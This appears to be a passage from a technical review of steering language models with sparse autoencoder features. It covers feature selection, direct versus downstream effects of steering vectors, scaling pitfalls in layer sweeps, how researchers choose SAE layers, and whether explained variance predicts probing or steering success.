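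In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved SAE steering mainly by finding better descriptions of the features. They matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With tags from several of the sites, SAE features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though not as well as prompting.

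They also required a minimum output score of 0.001, but this helped only modestly. Features chosen because they detect posts about a topic were often good at steering towards it. Arad and colleagues' distinction may therefore apply more to single words than to topics. A feature that responds to baseball posts can have a low input score if the words it promotes differ from the words that activate it.

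Jørgensen and Hansen's main SAEs had an L0 of only 10 or 11, and SAEs with a higher L0 seemed to steer about equally well. The sparser SAEs would normally explain less variance, so this is some evidence that explained variance matters little for steering even within a layer.

### A word, a topic and a refusal

A steering vector can affect the output in two ways. If researchers add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream going into layer $l$ of a model with $N$ layers, the total change at the end of the network is

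$$\delta_{\text{end}} = \alpha v + \sum_{k=l}^{N-1}\big[F_k(x_k+\delta_k)-F_k(x_k)\big],$$

where $\delta_k$ is the change that reaches layer $k$. The first term affects the next-token scores directly. The sum contains everything that later layers do differently because of the edit. An edit after the last layer has only the direct effect.

The direct effect is enough to promote a word. If $v$ points towards "hair", the model becomes more likely to write "hair" at every step, and at high strengths it writes little else. Writing about hairdressing is harder, because the model also has to make "scissors" or "appointment" more likely where they fit, while keeping the sentences grammatical. Later layers can make those adjustments if the edit is made at an early enough layer.

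To follow a plan, a model has to carry information across tokens. If it has to end a line of verse with a particular rhyme, for example, raising that word's probability at every step would make the model write it too soon. The plan also has to affect the words before the rhyme, so later tokens need access to it. Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. An edit to one of those layers would influence the rest of the text mainly through the words it made the model write.

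Refusal may involve both kinds of effect. A model can refuse because it has recognised a request as harmful, but a vector that only promotes "I'm sorry" may lead to the same reply. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3 models towards refusal at layers 18 and 19, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". By that rule, a reply that apologised and then answered the question would still count as a refusal.

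Their method of choosing features has a similar weakness. They took an example in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and the assistant declines, then looked for features that were often and strongly active on the assistant's reply. These could be features for the decision to refuse or for the wording of a refusal. High output scores in late layers are good evidence that a feature controls words, but whether it controls a topic, a plan or a refusal has to be tested separately.

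### Why a layer sweep can mislead

The same steering vector changes a layer with larger activations proportionally less. For example, the residual stream might have a length of 50 at an early layer and 400 at a late one. The last column assumes that the added vector is at right angles to the stream.

| Length of the stream | Length of the added vector | Relative change | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
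| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11.3° |
| 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 1.4° |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 11.3° |

Later layers normalise the residual stream before they use it, so they respond mainly to its direction. A sweep that adds a vector of length 10 at every layer would make the late layer look unresponsive, because the edit there would be only an eighth as large relative to the stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* avoids this by comparing layers using strengths that account for the stream's size.

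The correction can go wrong if massive activations dominate the average. If 99 tokens have activations of length 100 and one has an activation of length 10,000, the average length is 199. A vector with 20% of that length would be about 40% as long as an ordinary token's activation. The median length, which is 100 here, is a safer reference.

Trying many steering strengths at each layer also helps, because a single strength can favour one depth. In Wu and colleagues' results, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions at every layer. As strength increased, the presence of the concept rose and then fell at earlier layers but kept rising at later ones. Comparing layers at a single high strength could therefore rank late layers too high on concept presence, even if a weaker edit at an earlier layer gave better text.

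Even at the same relative strength, a late edit has fewer layers after it that could amplify or cancel it. Late steering may therefore succeed even if the model does not normally use the steered layer to control the behaviour.

Feature selection also complicates comparisons between SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the features that had the strongest statistical link to a behaviour was consistently suboptimal. If a selection method works better at one layer, that layer will seem to have better features. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, tuned their method on layer 32 and held out layer 17 to check that it generalised. A difference between those two layers could come from the tuning as well as from depth.

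### How researchers choose a layer

OpenAI and Anthropic chose different depths for their large SAEs in 2024. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used layers five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it specialised in next-token prediction. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Neither group based its choice on which layer's SAE had the highest explained variance.

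Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer but offers a wider range of dictionary sizes and L0s at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%), where the residual-stream SAEs have up to a million features. McDougall and colleagues recommend SAEs from this subset, with a medium L0 of 30 to 60, for steering and for finding features connected to a behaviour. For tracing a computation from layer to layer, they recommend their transcoders, which are available at every depth.

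Other choices of layer or SAE depend on the task or on what is already available. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because ordinary probes worked best there. For one of their tests, they picked an SAE because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its features. Jørgensen and Hansen chose layer 32 of the same model because they expected features in the second half to steer reasonably well. A layer can therefore become common in published research for practical reasons, so how often it is studied is weak evidence of its importance to the model.

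### Whether explained variance predicts the best layer

No published study appears to have correlated explained variance with probing or steering success across a model's layers. The 2026 studies that predict good steering layers instead measure how well classes separate, how closely examples agree, and how readily a concept can be read through the unembedding matrix. All three measurements are specific to a concept, while explained variance is one number for the whole layer.

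A concept can be easy to read and still account for very little of the variance. Suppose two equally common classes have averages 2 units apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Their d′ is 4, and a threshold would classify about 98% of examples correctly if the values are normally distributed. The variance along that direction is 1.25, so if the layer's total variance is 1,000, an SAE could miss the direction completely and its explained variance would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

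Published figures for Gemma 2 9B allow a rough comparison between explained variance and probe performance. Delisle and Tan compared layers 9, 21 and 35, and found that layer 21 had the highest total explained variance but the lowest share of content variance explained. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes did best at layer 20. Choosing a layer by total explained variance would therefore have given about the right depth for probing, while choosing by content variance, the better measure of reconstruction, would have led away from it. Three layers are too few to establish a correlation, and the probes used the original activations instead of SAE features.

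A larger study might well find a positive correlation between explained variance and probing results across layers, even if better reconstruction did nothing to make the features more useful. In Pythia, Skean and colleagues found that the activations of a text concentrate in fewer directions in the middle layers, where performance on their tasks also often peaked. A dominant direction inflates explained variance, so the middle layers could score well on both measures.
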